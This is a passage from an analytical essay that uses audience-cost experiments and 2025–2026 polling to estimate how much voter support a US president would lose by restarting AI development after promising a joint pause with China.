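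Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea with survey experiments and found that hawks do have an advantage at home. In one of these, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), 1,200 Americans read about a fictional president in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. The president was either a hawk or a dove, and he either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or changed nothing. Withdrawing raised disapproval by 35 points for the dove and by 12 points for the hawk. Respondents were more confident that the hawk was acting in the national interest and saw him as more moderate.

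Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost significantly more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk's approval rose and the dove's still fell.

A dovish president who blames a restart on China gives voters a reason to accept it, but also admits that the original gesture failed. Some voters will ask why the president trusted Beijing. A hawk would face the same question but have less to lose. Mattes and Weeks did not test what happens when the president reverses the gesture, so their experiment does not show how much support either leader would recover by restarting.

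On the truth of the accusation, the logic of acting against type favours the dove. Suppose voters start with a 30% belief that China is cheating. They expect a hawk to restart 95% of the time if China is cheating and 60% of the time if it isn't. They expect a dove to restart 60% of the time if China is cheating and 5% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their belief after seeing what the president does would be:

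| President | Belief in cheating after a restart | Belief in cheating if the pause continues |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 40% | 5% |
| Dove | 84% | 15% |

A dove's restart convinces most voters that China is cheating, but a hawk's barely changes their minds, because they expected a hawk to restart on thin evidence. A hawk has the advantage in keeping the pause, since voters assume a hawk would have ended it if China were really cheating.

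The dove's advantage depends on voters believing that doves restart only with good reason. Goldfien notes that doves have political incentives to take tougher positions to avoid being called soft. If voters think a dove would restart 30% of the time when there has been no cheating, the 84% in the table falls to 46%, close to the figure for the hawk. Friedman's findings add to this worry because they suggest that looking tough can help a leader politically.

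The same lack of trust affects treaties. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that dovish presidents can get arms control agreements through the Senate but have to concede more to do so. In their model, a president knows whether the other side will comply, while most senators don't. A very dovish president would cut weapons even without a reliable partner, so the president's word alone cannot reassure the Senate. A well-informed, hawkish senator can reassure it by endorsing the treaty. The president may have to win that endorsement with concessions, usually by spending more on weapons that the treaty does not cover.

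Kreps and colleagues compared two Republican presidents with two Democratic ones. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their arms treaties with Moscow ratified. Barack Obama won ratification of the New START treaty only by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter nearly secured ratification of SALT II in return for higher defence spending, but a series of crises made Americans more suspicious of the Soviet Union, and ratification came to require too many concessions.

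A dove who wanted support for an AI pause might similarly have to make concessions to sceptics, perhaps by funding military AI outside the agreement or the upkeep of data centres so they are ready to restart. These concessions would make it easier to begin the pause, but also quicker to abandon it. A hawk would need to concede less at the start, so the terms of the pause might leave less capacity ready to restart.

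Endorsements would matter again when the president accused China, because senators on the intelligence committees could see evidence that the public could not. A hawk's endorsement is the convincing one when a president wants a treaty, but for a restart it would be that of a senator who had strongly supported the pause. A hawkish president would need that senator's endorsement more than a dovish president would, for the reason shown in the table.

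It is doubtful that ordinary voters follow such arguments closely. Kreps and colleagues cite a survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. The disadvantage that doves faced was in the Senate, and it does not measure how many votes a president would lose in an election.

### How much Americans want to lead in AI

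A president who blames China for the resumption will gain more if voters care about staying ahead. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. Almost the same shares gave those ratings when asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader.

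A larger and more recent survey found less enthusiasm. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults said in June 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. The two surveys can be reconciled, since 77% of Pew's respondents gave leadership at least some importance, close to RAND's 72%, and a rating of 6 out of 10 in RAND's survey is not a strong endorsement. Neither organisation asked what people would give up for the lead.

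Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered leading in AI extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. A Republican president who restarted AI development to keep up with China would therefore have a more receptive party than a Democratic president would.

Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% were unsure. Many voters would take an accusation of cheating to mean that China was extending its lead. Kahneman and Renshon's work suggests that people take greater risks when they think they are losing, which would help a president arguing for a restart. But some voters who already think China is ahead may have got used to being behind.

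American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigns to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China, measured hostility more directly through a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. The share who called China a rival or an adversary was 42 points larger than the share who called it an ally or a potential partner (American Compass, 2026). The think tank classed 39% of voters as strong China hawks because they saw China as a rival or an adversary and opposed Chinese investment and chip exports.

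Support for winning the AI race was more divided. American Compass's summary gives the share who thought winning was very or somewhat important as 54%, but its chart gives 50%. A quarter of voters chose the answer that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from progress. Despite voters' hostility toward China, 66% wanted Trump's coming summit in Beijing to produce a deal that would increase economic cooperation, while 12% wanted him to take a hard line. Even among the strong hawks, 55% preferred the deal.

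### The case Trump and his allies make

The Trump administration already argues that slowing down would hand China an advantage. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes how the president and his allies responded to technology executives who asked for a slower pace that September. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He favours light regulation because he thinks AI will greatly strengthen the American economy.

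He also called the warnings a "hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. He questioned why the leaders of any industry would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, suspected that the leading companies wanted regulations to hold back newer competitors. Sacks added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that it had a selfish reason to, because it could face huge liability claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

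A president who had promised a pause could borrow the argument about China but would struggle to use the rest. Calling the danger a hoax would leave no good explanation for having halted AI training. Blaming China avoids this difficulty, because the president can say the pause was right as long as both countries kept it.

The administration accepts that security can justify stopping a particular system. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban covered only those two models, not AI development in general, so it is weak evidence of how Trump's supporters would react to a president who restarted development after a general halt.

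### Whether voters see AI as a weapon

Much of the evidence for this view concerns war and military force. Mattes and Weeks asked about troops, Kreps and colleagues studied nuclear treaties, and Friedman's election data are about the defence budget. Voters who approve of more missiles usually see them as a threat to someone else. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the pause, and they might expect it to harm Americans first, so a president who restarted development could look reckless instead of strong.

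The objection is weaker against Friedman's experiment. He also counts unwillingness to compromise with other countries as hawkish, and his 26 issues included sanctions on Russia and closer ties with Cuba. None was about AI, but leaving a joint pause would be a refusal to compromise by his definition.

Many voters also connect Chinese technology with Chinese military power. In the American Compass survey, 70% said that the Chinese Communist Party controls both the country's private companies and its military, so anything that helps one can help the other. Concern about the military side of China's AI progress outweighed lack of concern by 77 points among baby boomers and by 36 points among the youngest voters. RAND found that people who knew more about AI were no more worried about Chinese leadership than people who knew less. It took this as a sign that the worry comes from rivalry with China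 in general.

Voters who see AI as part of that rivalry may still prefer a response to cheating other than resuming development. American Compass found that 58% of respondents wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, and it reported a majority in each party. A president could answer a Chinese breach by cutting off chips and other technology while keeping American training halted. Voters could approve of that as a tough response, and it might slow the Chinese laboratory, which restarting American development would not do.

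## The view that too few voters would care

A voter can tell a pollster that they disapprove of a president for restarting AI development and still vote for the president's party, because switching parties would mean giving up whatever their old party offered on prices, health care or immigration. On this view, a rise or fall in the president's approval after a restart would hardly matter, because few people base their vote on AI and most vote for the same party every time.

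If that is right, the political loss *L* overstates the danger, because it counts points of approval, not votes. The president loses *V* = *L* × *s* × *w* points of the vote, where *s* is the share of the lost supporters who had planned to vote for the president, and *w* is the share of that group who change their vote because of the restart. If approval falls by 20 points, *s* is one half and *w* is 6%, the president loses 0.6 points. If all of these voters switch to the opponent, the president's lead shrinks by 1.2 points. That could decide a very close election, but a president who expected a large gain from restarting would probably accept that loss.

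Some of the disapproval measured in experiments could never turn into votes. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes an experiment in which Americans read about either a US president or the leader of a named foreign country backing down from a threat. Respondents disapproved in both cases, although they could never vote against the foreign leader. The researchers concluded that people were not simply protecting their own country's reputation. Respondents may partly have been giving a general opinion of leaders who don't follow through, which need not affect how they vote.

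### Empty threats in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the crises since 1945 for democratic leaders who lost support at home because they failed to carry out a threat. They chose the cases most likely to support audience cost theory, those with clear ultimatums or an aroused public. They found no clear case in which a public opposed using force, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through, which would have been the best evidence for the theory.

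The Suez crisis of 1956 came closest to a pure test. Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its troops back from the Suez Canal and let their own forces in. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days under American financial pressure. In September, 49% of Britons had disapproved of sending such an ultimatum and 34% approved. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned two months later because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics attacked him for using force or for misleading Parliament, and hardly mentioned the gap between the ultimatum and what followed.

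President Jimmy Carter did suffer for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. In April 1980 he said military action would be the only step left if new sanctions failed to free the American diplomats held in Tehran. A rescue mission failed a week later, and he took no other military action. By June, 74% of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But 58% had already wanted stronger action in January, before his threat. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public punished him for weakness and incompetence, and they found no direct complaints that his actions didn't match his threats. The hostages were still captive on election day, but only 8% of voters said the issue was the main influence on their choice.

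Two other crises look better for the theory. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his angry letters to China in 1959 and reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the disputed land. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy regretted having publicly warned the Soviet Union about missiles in Cuba, because doing nothing would now look worse. Snyder and Borghard accept that Kennedy's advisers worried about voters, but argue that Americans wanted a tough policy on Cuba before he gave the warning, so voters would have punished him for backing down even if he had stayed silent. Indians learned of the border dispute only when Nehru published the letters. Snyder and Borghard argue that the Indian public then opposed concessions because it saw China as an aggressor and expected India to win, not because Nehru had staked his credibility.

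Rival governments also seem to have paid little attention to whether a leader was free to change course. Films of an anti-war rally in London helped persuade Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that he did not need to go into hiding. Mao Zedong apparently took criticism in the Indian press as a sign of what the Indian government was doing. Chinese leaders might similarly look at whether Americans wanted an AI pause and give little weight to the president's promise to keep it. The promise would then do little to reassure them, even if American voters were ready to enforce it.

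The evidence has two weaknesses. No pollster asked Americans in 1980 whether Carter had broken his word, so the lack of complaints may partly reflect which questions were asked. Eden's ratings held steady, but relief at the ceasefire could have offset a penalty.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he studied crises between great powers, at least one of them a democracy, that ended without war. *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) summarises his argument that leaders avoid public commitments that would tie their hands, and use vague threats and private talks instead. When leaders do commit themselves, he argues, their opponents take no notice, and other factors explain the outcome better.

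Slantchev thinks the first two claims are hard to reconcile. If breaking a public commitment does leaders no political harm, they have no reason to avoid making one. If it does harm them, opponents would have to be remarkably dense to ignore that every time. He adds that some of Trachtenberg's own cases support the theory. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco. His government then suffered heavy political damage for accepting what Germans saw as a humiliation.

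Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the sceptics' doubts about the theory but don't think historical case studies can settle the matter. The statistical estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* suggest that a free press and the rules for removing leaders affect the size of a country's audience costs. This work gives good reason to think that voters' views of a policy usually matter more than the leader's consistency, but it doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant.

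Snyder and Borghard also looked only at threats made during a crisis, and took no position on promises. A president would probably make a pause pledge in a calmer period, perhaps after months of negotiation, and voters might remember it better than a warning to a foreign government. Their point about the public's attention to policy applies most easily to a pause. If Americans wanted AI development to restart, few might dwell on the promise, just as few Britons dwelt on the ultimatum once the fighting had stopped.

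### How much AI matters to voters

People can believe that AI is extremely dangerous without making it a priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

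A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably kill everyone but did not name it as one of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did name AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the rate was about one in 18. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to call AI a top issue.

An even smaller share chose AI in *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters from the news company Puck. In that poll, 2% called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% called it the second biggest. The cost of living was a top-two issue for 45%, and national security was one for 9%. Concern about security may matter if the president justifies a restart by pointing to China, because voters who care about security could then judge the restart without thinking of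 it as an AI issue.

Both polls came before September 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace, so they may understate how much voters care now. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reported in March that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had grown in importance more than any other over the previous year.

Blue Rose also tested more than a thousand political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Those with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The example Blue Rose gives warns of mass unemployment and promises a new job, health care and housing to people whose work AI takes over, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. In a separate survey, 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

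AI could therefore become a major issue without voters caring much about the pledge itself. A president who restarted development would be most vulnerable politically if people then began losing jobs. Opponents could use the broken promise to argue that the president had known the risks and gone ahead anyway, which would be more damaging than only accusing the president of dishonesty.

### Party loyalty and the broken promise

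Experiments suggest that strong party loyalty does not protect a president from being penalised by his or her own supporters. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested this between Donald Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration. Respondents read about a leader, identified as Trump, Barack Obama or "The President", who made a threat and backed down. Republicans and Democrats penalised Trump equally, and their judgements of the other leaders did not differ by party either.

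*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) had found much the same with unnamed presidents. In its first experiment, run with 10,400 Americans in late 2006, a foreign country invaded its neighbour and the United States never used force. Approval was 40% for a president who had said the United States would stay out, 25% for one who had said it would "not tolerate" the invasion, and 16% for one who had promised that the military would protect the smaller country. The penalty grew from about 15 points to 24 as the commitment became more specific, and it did not depend on the president's party. A president who promised a "responsible pause" might lose less approval by restarting than one who promised to permit no training above a stated amount of computing power.

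Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, with 2,500 people in October 2008, included wars. A president who promised to defend the smaller country and then did nothing had 24% approval. One who kept the promise, lost 4,000 American troops and failed to drive out the invader had 40%. Approval was lower after a broken promise than after a lost war, so the penalty for breaking a promise is hard to dismiss.

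Snyder and Borghard argue that survey experiments of this kind draw attention to the broken commitment in a way that news coverage may not. Respondents read a short story that contains little besides the promise and its abandonment. Voters would hear about an AI restart alongside reports on prices, scandals and wars, and some would have forgotten the pledge.

Baseline approval also depends heavily on party. When the president simply stayed out of the war, 56% of Democratic respondents approved if the president was a Democrat and 17% if the president was a Republican. That 39-point gap is more than three times the 11-point overall penalty for backing down in the same experiment, although it is based on a fairly small group of respondents. A Republican voter can think less of a Republican president for breaking a promise and still rate that president far above any Democrat. In Puck's poll,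 only 9% of likely voters leaned towards neither party.

The two teams disagree about whether the president can reduce the penalty by justifying the decision. Trager and Vavreck had the president say that using force was not in the country's interests at the time, and the penalty stayed the same. Evers and colleagues found that a similar appeal to America's interest reduced the penalty for both Trump and Obama, and that even Democrats accepted this reason from Trump. Presidents may therefore be able to recover some approval before voters decide whether to switch.

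Voters also need to see the other party as better on AI for that to happen. For each issue, the table shows the share of voters who put it in their top two in Puck's July poll and the Democratic lead on it in Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey. The last column gives the share in Quinnipiac's survey who named neither party, because they either saw no difference or had no opinion.

| Issue | In voters' top two | Democratic lead | Named neither party |
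|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 45% | 13 points | 14% |
| Corruption | 30% | 12 points | 22% |
| The economy | 22% | 6 points | 10% |
| Immigration | 18% | 3 points | 9% |
| Health care | 13% | 24 points | 14% |
| Artificial intelligence | 4% | 13 points | 29% |

The Democrats led by as much on AI as on the cost of living, but far fewer voters cared about AI, and twice as many named neither party on it. The lead is also uncertain, since AP-NORC found almost no lead that same month. In Puck's poll, 22% were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 3% on the economy.

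Voters without firm opinions often follow their party's leaders, which would help a president defend a restart to his or her own party. But because their opinions aren't firm, these voters could also turn against the president quickly if the restart went badly.

### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections were an early test of whether AI could change how people voted. Five weeks before the elections, a Quinnipiac poll put the Democrats ahead by 51% to 39% in the race for the House, and they later won both chambers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI probably decided few races other than some local ones. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done better than those backed by the industry, so candidates may still have reason to fear the issue.

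None of these candidates had paused AI development and then resumed it, so voters had no broken pledge to react to. The results show how little AI mattered in an ordinary campaign.

Local votes on data centres went strongly against the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports 41 such measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. But opposition to a nearby building is a poor guide to opinion on AI itself, so these results are weak evidence that voters will punish anyone who speeds up AI.

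The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, but neither change was statistically significant. Opposition to data centres can evidently grow quickly while views on AI stay about the same.

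Ballot measures also remove the trade-off that makes AI a weak issue in other elections. Someone can reject a data centre without giving up a preferred party or its health policy, whereas voters judging a president have only one vote for everything the president has done. A national referendum on ending a pause would be closer to the data-centre votes, but a president could restart development without holding one.

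### Whether a restart could make voters care

Voters can suddenly start to care about an issue, and a restart might make them care about AI. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular before the court overturned it in 2022. But in Jain's account, polls did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans until it happened. He expects opinion on AI to move similarly once people feel its effects.

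The same poll gives some support to this argument. In most industries, voters opposed banning automation, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make voters care more about AI in general.

The comparison with *Roe* works less well for the first days of a restart. The decision overturning *Roe* let states ban abortion at once, and many women could see what they had lost. When companies start training a large model, most people's lives don't change, and the model may take months to appear. Voters who reacted immediately would be reacting to the news and the broken promise. A stronger reaction could come later, if the new model began to replace workers or caused an accident.

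Yet the pause would have made AI more prominent than it is in today's polls. The president would have announced it, defended it against critics and perhaps negotiated it with China. Reversing such a well-known decision would attract more attention than continuing a policy of light regulation that few people follow. The low priority voters give AI in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about how they would react to a restart than about how they would react to an ordinary AI bill.

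Attention can also fade. In Puck's July 2026 poll, four years after the court overturned *Roe*, only 2% of likely voters put abortion in their top two issues. If a president restarted AI development early in a term, most voters might have stopped thinking about the promise by the next election. Leaders do consider such timing. Trager and Vavreck cite White House tapes from 1971 in which Henry Kissinger advised Richard Nixon to delay leaving Vietnam, so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. But restarting AI development early would also leave more time for the new models to cause harm before the election.

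## What experiments show about breaking a promise not to act

The three views disagree partly about how much support a president would lose just for breaking the promise. Most audience cost experiments don't measure this for a case like AI, because they test empty threats, in which a leader threatens to act and then doesn't. Restarting AI training would be "backing in", or acting after promising not to, which researchers have studied far less.

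Levy and colleagues open with the example of Abraham Lincoln, who said in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. He repeated the promise in late April, after Southern forces had bombarded Fort Sumter. By the end of June he was calling war councils to approve an attack at Manassas in Virginia. The standard model of a crisis did not cover such a leader, because it assumed that a president who made no threat stayed out. Levy and colleagues added a step at which a president who has promised to stay out can either keep the promise or send troops. They reasoned that if voters dislike inconsistency as such, they should punish a leader for breaking a promise to stay out as well as for backing down from a threat.

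### Six versions of a war

Between June and August 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of six randomly assigned versions of the invasion story from Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). The wording avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and "stood firm", and no version revealed how the war turned out. The last column shows the share of participants who strongly or somewhat approved of how the president had handled the situation.

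| Group | What the president said | What the president did | Respondents | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | The US will stay out | Sent no troops | 369 | 51% |
| Back in | The US will stay out | Sent troops | 372 | 41% |
| Back in, new information | The US will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 370 | 51% |
| Back out | The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent no troops | 372 | 29% |
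| Back out, new information | The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent no troops, citing new information | 378 | 65% |
| Go in | The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 365 | 53% |

In the two groups with new information, the president had learned something suggesting that changing course was in America's interests, and military experts agreed.

The fairest comparison is between presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Among those who stayed out of the war without citing new information, the one who had threatened to join it was 22 points less popular than the one who had promised not to (95% confidence interval 16 to 30). Among those who went to war, the one who had promised to stay out was 12 points less popular than the one who had threatened to fight (95% confidence interval 4 to 19). Breaking a promise of restraint therefore reduced the president's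 popularity by about half as much as making an empty threat, a statistically significant difference.

The respondents were younger and better educated than American adults overall. About 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of all adults, and 47% had a college degree, compared with 30%. Levy and colleagues found similar effects within particular groups, such as men or graduates, though with less certainty because the groups were smaller. Age could matter more for AI than it did for an invented war, since Pew found that young Americans care much less than old ones about leading in AI. A sample like this one might therefore be less supportive of a restart than the public.

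The survey could have inflated the penalties by asking respondents to rate the president's first statement before they learned what happened next, which may have made the later change of course more noticeable. Levy and colleagues left that question out of a smaller follow-up survey and got much the same results.

### Splitting the ten-point fall

A president who has promised to stay out of the war can expect 51% approval for keeping the promise and 41% for breaking it. That fall of 10 points is the sum of a policy effect and an inconsistency penalty. The presidents at 51% and 53% both kept their word, so the gap between them gives the effect of going to war. The presidents at 53% and 41% both went to war, so the gap between them gives the effect of breaking the promise:

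(53 − 51) + (41 − 53) = +2 − 12 = −10

In the notation used earlier, *P* is 2, *I* is 12 and the political loss *L* is 10. With new information, the sum becomes

(53 − 51) + (51 − 53) = +2 − 2 = 0

and the president loses nothing by breaking the promise.

The totals of −10 and zero compare the two choices open to a president who has already promised, so they don't depend on how we divide them. The division is less certain, because measuring the penalty properly requires a president who went to war after saying nothing, and no group read about one. The president with 53% approval had threatened war and then gone to war, and some respondents may have approved of that consistency. If a president who had said nothing would have had 48% approval for going to war, then 5 of the 12 points were credit for keeping a threat, breaking the promise lowered approval by only 7 points, and the policy effect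 was −3.

The error could also run the other way. If some people disapprove of threatening force at all, as Kertzer and Brutger argue, the president at 53% had already lost some support by making the threat, and a silent president would have done better than 53%. To see how much this could matter, assume that voters punish inconsistency by the same amount, *c*, in both directions. Let a threat change approval by *t* and the use of force change it by *f*, starting from the 51% who approved of staying out. The other three groups then give

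*t* + *f* = 2 (go in)

*f* − *c* = −10 (back in)

*t* − *c* = −22 (back out)

and the solution is *f* = 7, *t* = −5 and *c* = 17. On this reading, voters punish a broken promise and an empty threat equally, by 17 points. Backing out only looks worse because the president who backs out has also made a threat, which costs 5 points. Three equations with three unknowns will usually fit, so the neat solution is no evidence that the reading is right. But it means that the same approval figures are compatible with a penalty for backing in of 7 points or of 17.

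A similar problem affects the groups with new information, because no experts endorsed the war when the president went to war as threatened. If an endorsement would have raised that president's approval from 53% to 60%, the policy effect with new information was +9 and the penalty was −9. The total is still zero, but respondents would have been persuaded that the war was a good idea without forgiving the broken promise.

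Approval of the president who backed out gives some reason to think this happened. With new information, 65% of respondents approved of that president, 14 points more than approved of the one who had promised all along to stay out. Forgiving the reversal could at most have made the two equally popular, unless people also liked the original threat. Respondents who read that military experts opposed the war were probably more pleased that the country stayed out of it.

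Levy and colleagues later tested the two parts of the explanation separately. One group read only about the new intelligence, and another read only about the experts' agreement. Each part reduced the penalty, and the new intelligence reduced it slightly more.

### Why backing in cost less

Levy and colleagues had no theory that predicted a smaller penalty for backing in, but they offer two possible explanations. The first is that people assume a president who goes to war after promising not to must have learned something important. Among respondents who weren't told of any new information, those who read about backing in were 8 points more likely than those who read about backing out to think the president had received some. People who already assume the president had a good reason have less reason to disapprove, and giving them an explanation should raise their approval less. New information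 did raise approval by only 10 points for backing in, compared with 36 for backing out. But an 8-point difference in belief seems too small to explain much of the asymmetry, and Levy and colleagues admit they can't say why people make this assumption.

The second explanation is that the threat and the promise were worded differently. The threat named the event that would trigger it, so anyone could see when the president had failed to carry it out, whereas the promise to stay out named no conditions, and respondents may have added their own. Levy and colleagues think many people took it to mean that the United States would stay out "at this time", so sending troops later would hardly have broken it. They suggested comparing that wording with a flat "we will not intervene" and with a promise never to intervene under any circumstances, but left the test to later research.

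They also asked what people thought the president had damaged. The gaps below are again between presidents who ended up doing the same thing.

| Judgement of the president's conduct | Increase after backing out | Increase after backing in |
|---|---|---|
| The president is incompetent | More than 30 points | 8 points |
| It hurt America's reputation | More than 30 points | Very little |
| Other countries will doubt future American threats and promises | More than 30 points | More than 30 points |

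Respondents thought that backing out of a threat and backing in after promising to stay out would both make other countries less likely to believe the United States, but they punished backing in only about half as much. Presidents therefore seem to lose less support for damaging the credibility of American promises than for looking weak or incompetent. Levy and colleagues suspect that people take "reputation" to mean a reputation for carrying out threats, which a president who sends troops hasn't harmed. They treat these answers as preliminary because the questions overlap and people may have understood them differently.

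Voters might react the same way to a president who restarted AI development, agreeing that nobody would trust the next American pledge but not disapproving very strongly. The respondents were only guessing what other countries would think, but if foreign governments did lose trust, the United States would find it harder to negotiate a second pause.

### A repeat that found no penalty

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again penalized a president for backing out, as in many other studies, but not for backing in. They were no less supportive of a president who went to war after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent. The paper concludes that researchers may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that it matters only in some periods and settings. American troops were leaving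 Afghanistan that summer, which may have affected how people felt about promises to stay out of wars, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

A penalty of a few points is compatible with both experiments, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The original interval went down to 4 points, and a penalty that small is hard to detect. With about 370 people in each group and approval near 50%, chance alone can easily move the gap between two groups by 7 points in either direction. If the true penalty were 5 points, an experiment of that size would find a statistically significant effect only about a quarter of the time. A penalty of 12 points or more looks less likely than it did in 2015.

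### Incompetence instead of inconsistency

Kertzer and Brutger concluded from their experiment that the traditional design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis go further in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), arguing that voters mostly judge whether a leader is competent, meaning able to achieve the outcome voters want or expect.

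In the Duck of Minerva post, Nomikos argues that when people read that a president backed down and the story gives no reason, they guess at one. They may suppose that the president knew something about the enemy, or had misjudged the situation from the start. These guesses affect how competent they think the president is, and therefore whether they approve. Nomikos and Sambanis attribute a 28% drop in approval to perceived incompetence, far more than they attribute to inconsistency.

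To give respondents the same expectations, the researchers told them whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When people believed it would succeed, they approved less of a president who stayed out from the beginning, so a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down lost less additional approval. The measured penalty for an empty threat therefore depends on whether people think the intervention would have succeeded.

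This criticism applies most directly to backing out. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the president who backed in looked only slightly less competent than the one who went to war as threatened, so doubts about competence probably explain less of the 12-point loss for backing in than of the 22-point loss for backing out. People may also have thought the president incompetent because of the change of course. In that case the loss of approval still results from breaking the commitment, and a rival government has no reason to care how voters explain it.

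The distinction does matter if voters wait to see how things turn out. Suppose a president who breaks a pause pledge loses 3 points if the new models work well and 20 if they cause a serious accident. A president who puts the chance of an accident at 20% expects to lose about 6 points, and one who puts it at 5% about 4. The pledge would be weakest for a president who was confident that the technology was safe, even if that confidence was mistaken.

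### Hawks mind inconsistency more than doves do

In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), Brutger and Kertzer used survey experiments and automated text analysis and found that the public cares about the country's reputation, but that hawks and doves understand it differently. Hawks worry that inconsistency will damage it, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence and intervening abroad.

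Party doesn't seem to divide people in the same way. Evers and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for an empty threat. A president deciding whether to restart AI development would therefore learn more from how hawkish supporters are than from their party.

If the finding extends to AI, the voters who most dislike broken promises are often those who would welcome a restart aimed at China. In an invented example, the president gains 15 points among hawks for restarting and loses 12 for breaking the promise, a net gain of 3. Among doves, the president loses 15 points for restarting and 4 for breaking the promise, a total loss of 19. If the president's supporters are 80% hawks and 20% doves, the president gains 9 points among them by restarting without having made a promise, but loses 1.4 by restarting after making one. If the proportions are reversed, the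 president loses 9 points without a promise and 14.6 with one.

In this example, the promise matters more for the president with hawkish supporters, because it turns a popular restart into a slightly unpopular one. The president with dovish supporters has good reason not to restart even without a promise. Beijing might therefore learn more from a promise made by the president with hawkish supporters.

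But hawks may object only to inconsistency that looks weak. Much of the research on how they judge inconsistency concerns threats, whereas a president who restarts AI training to keep up with China has moved in the direction hawks tend to prefer. If they don't see that as weak, their penalty could be much smaller than 12 points, and the hawkish president's pledge would lose most of its value.

The leader's gender may matter too. *Do Women Make More Credible Threats?* (2020) reports survey experiments showing that female leaders have political incentives to act tough in military crises, to counter the stereotype that women are weak. A woman who had agreed to an AI pause might feel more pressure than a man to end it if China were accused of cheating.

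### From an invented war to an AI restart

No published experiment appears to have tested how voters would judge a president who restarts AI development after promising to pause it. The war experiments provide the closest figures, but both parts of the political loss could differ for AI.

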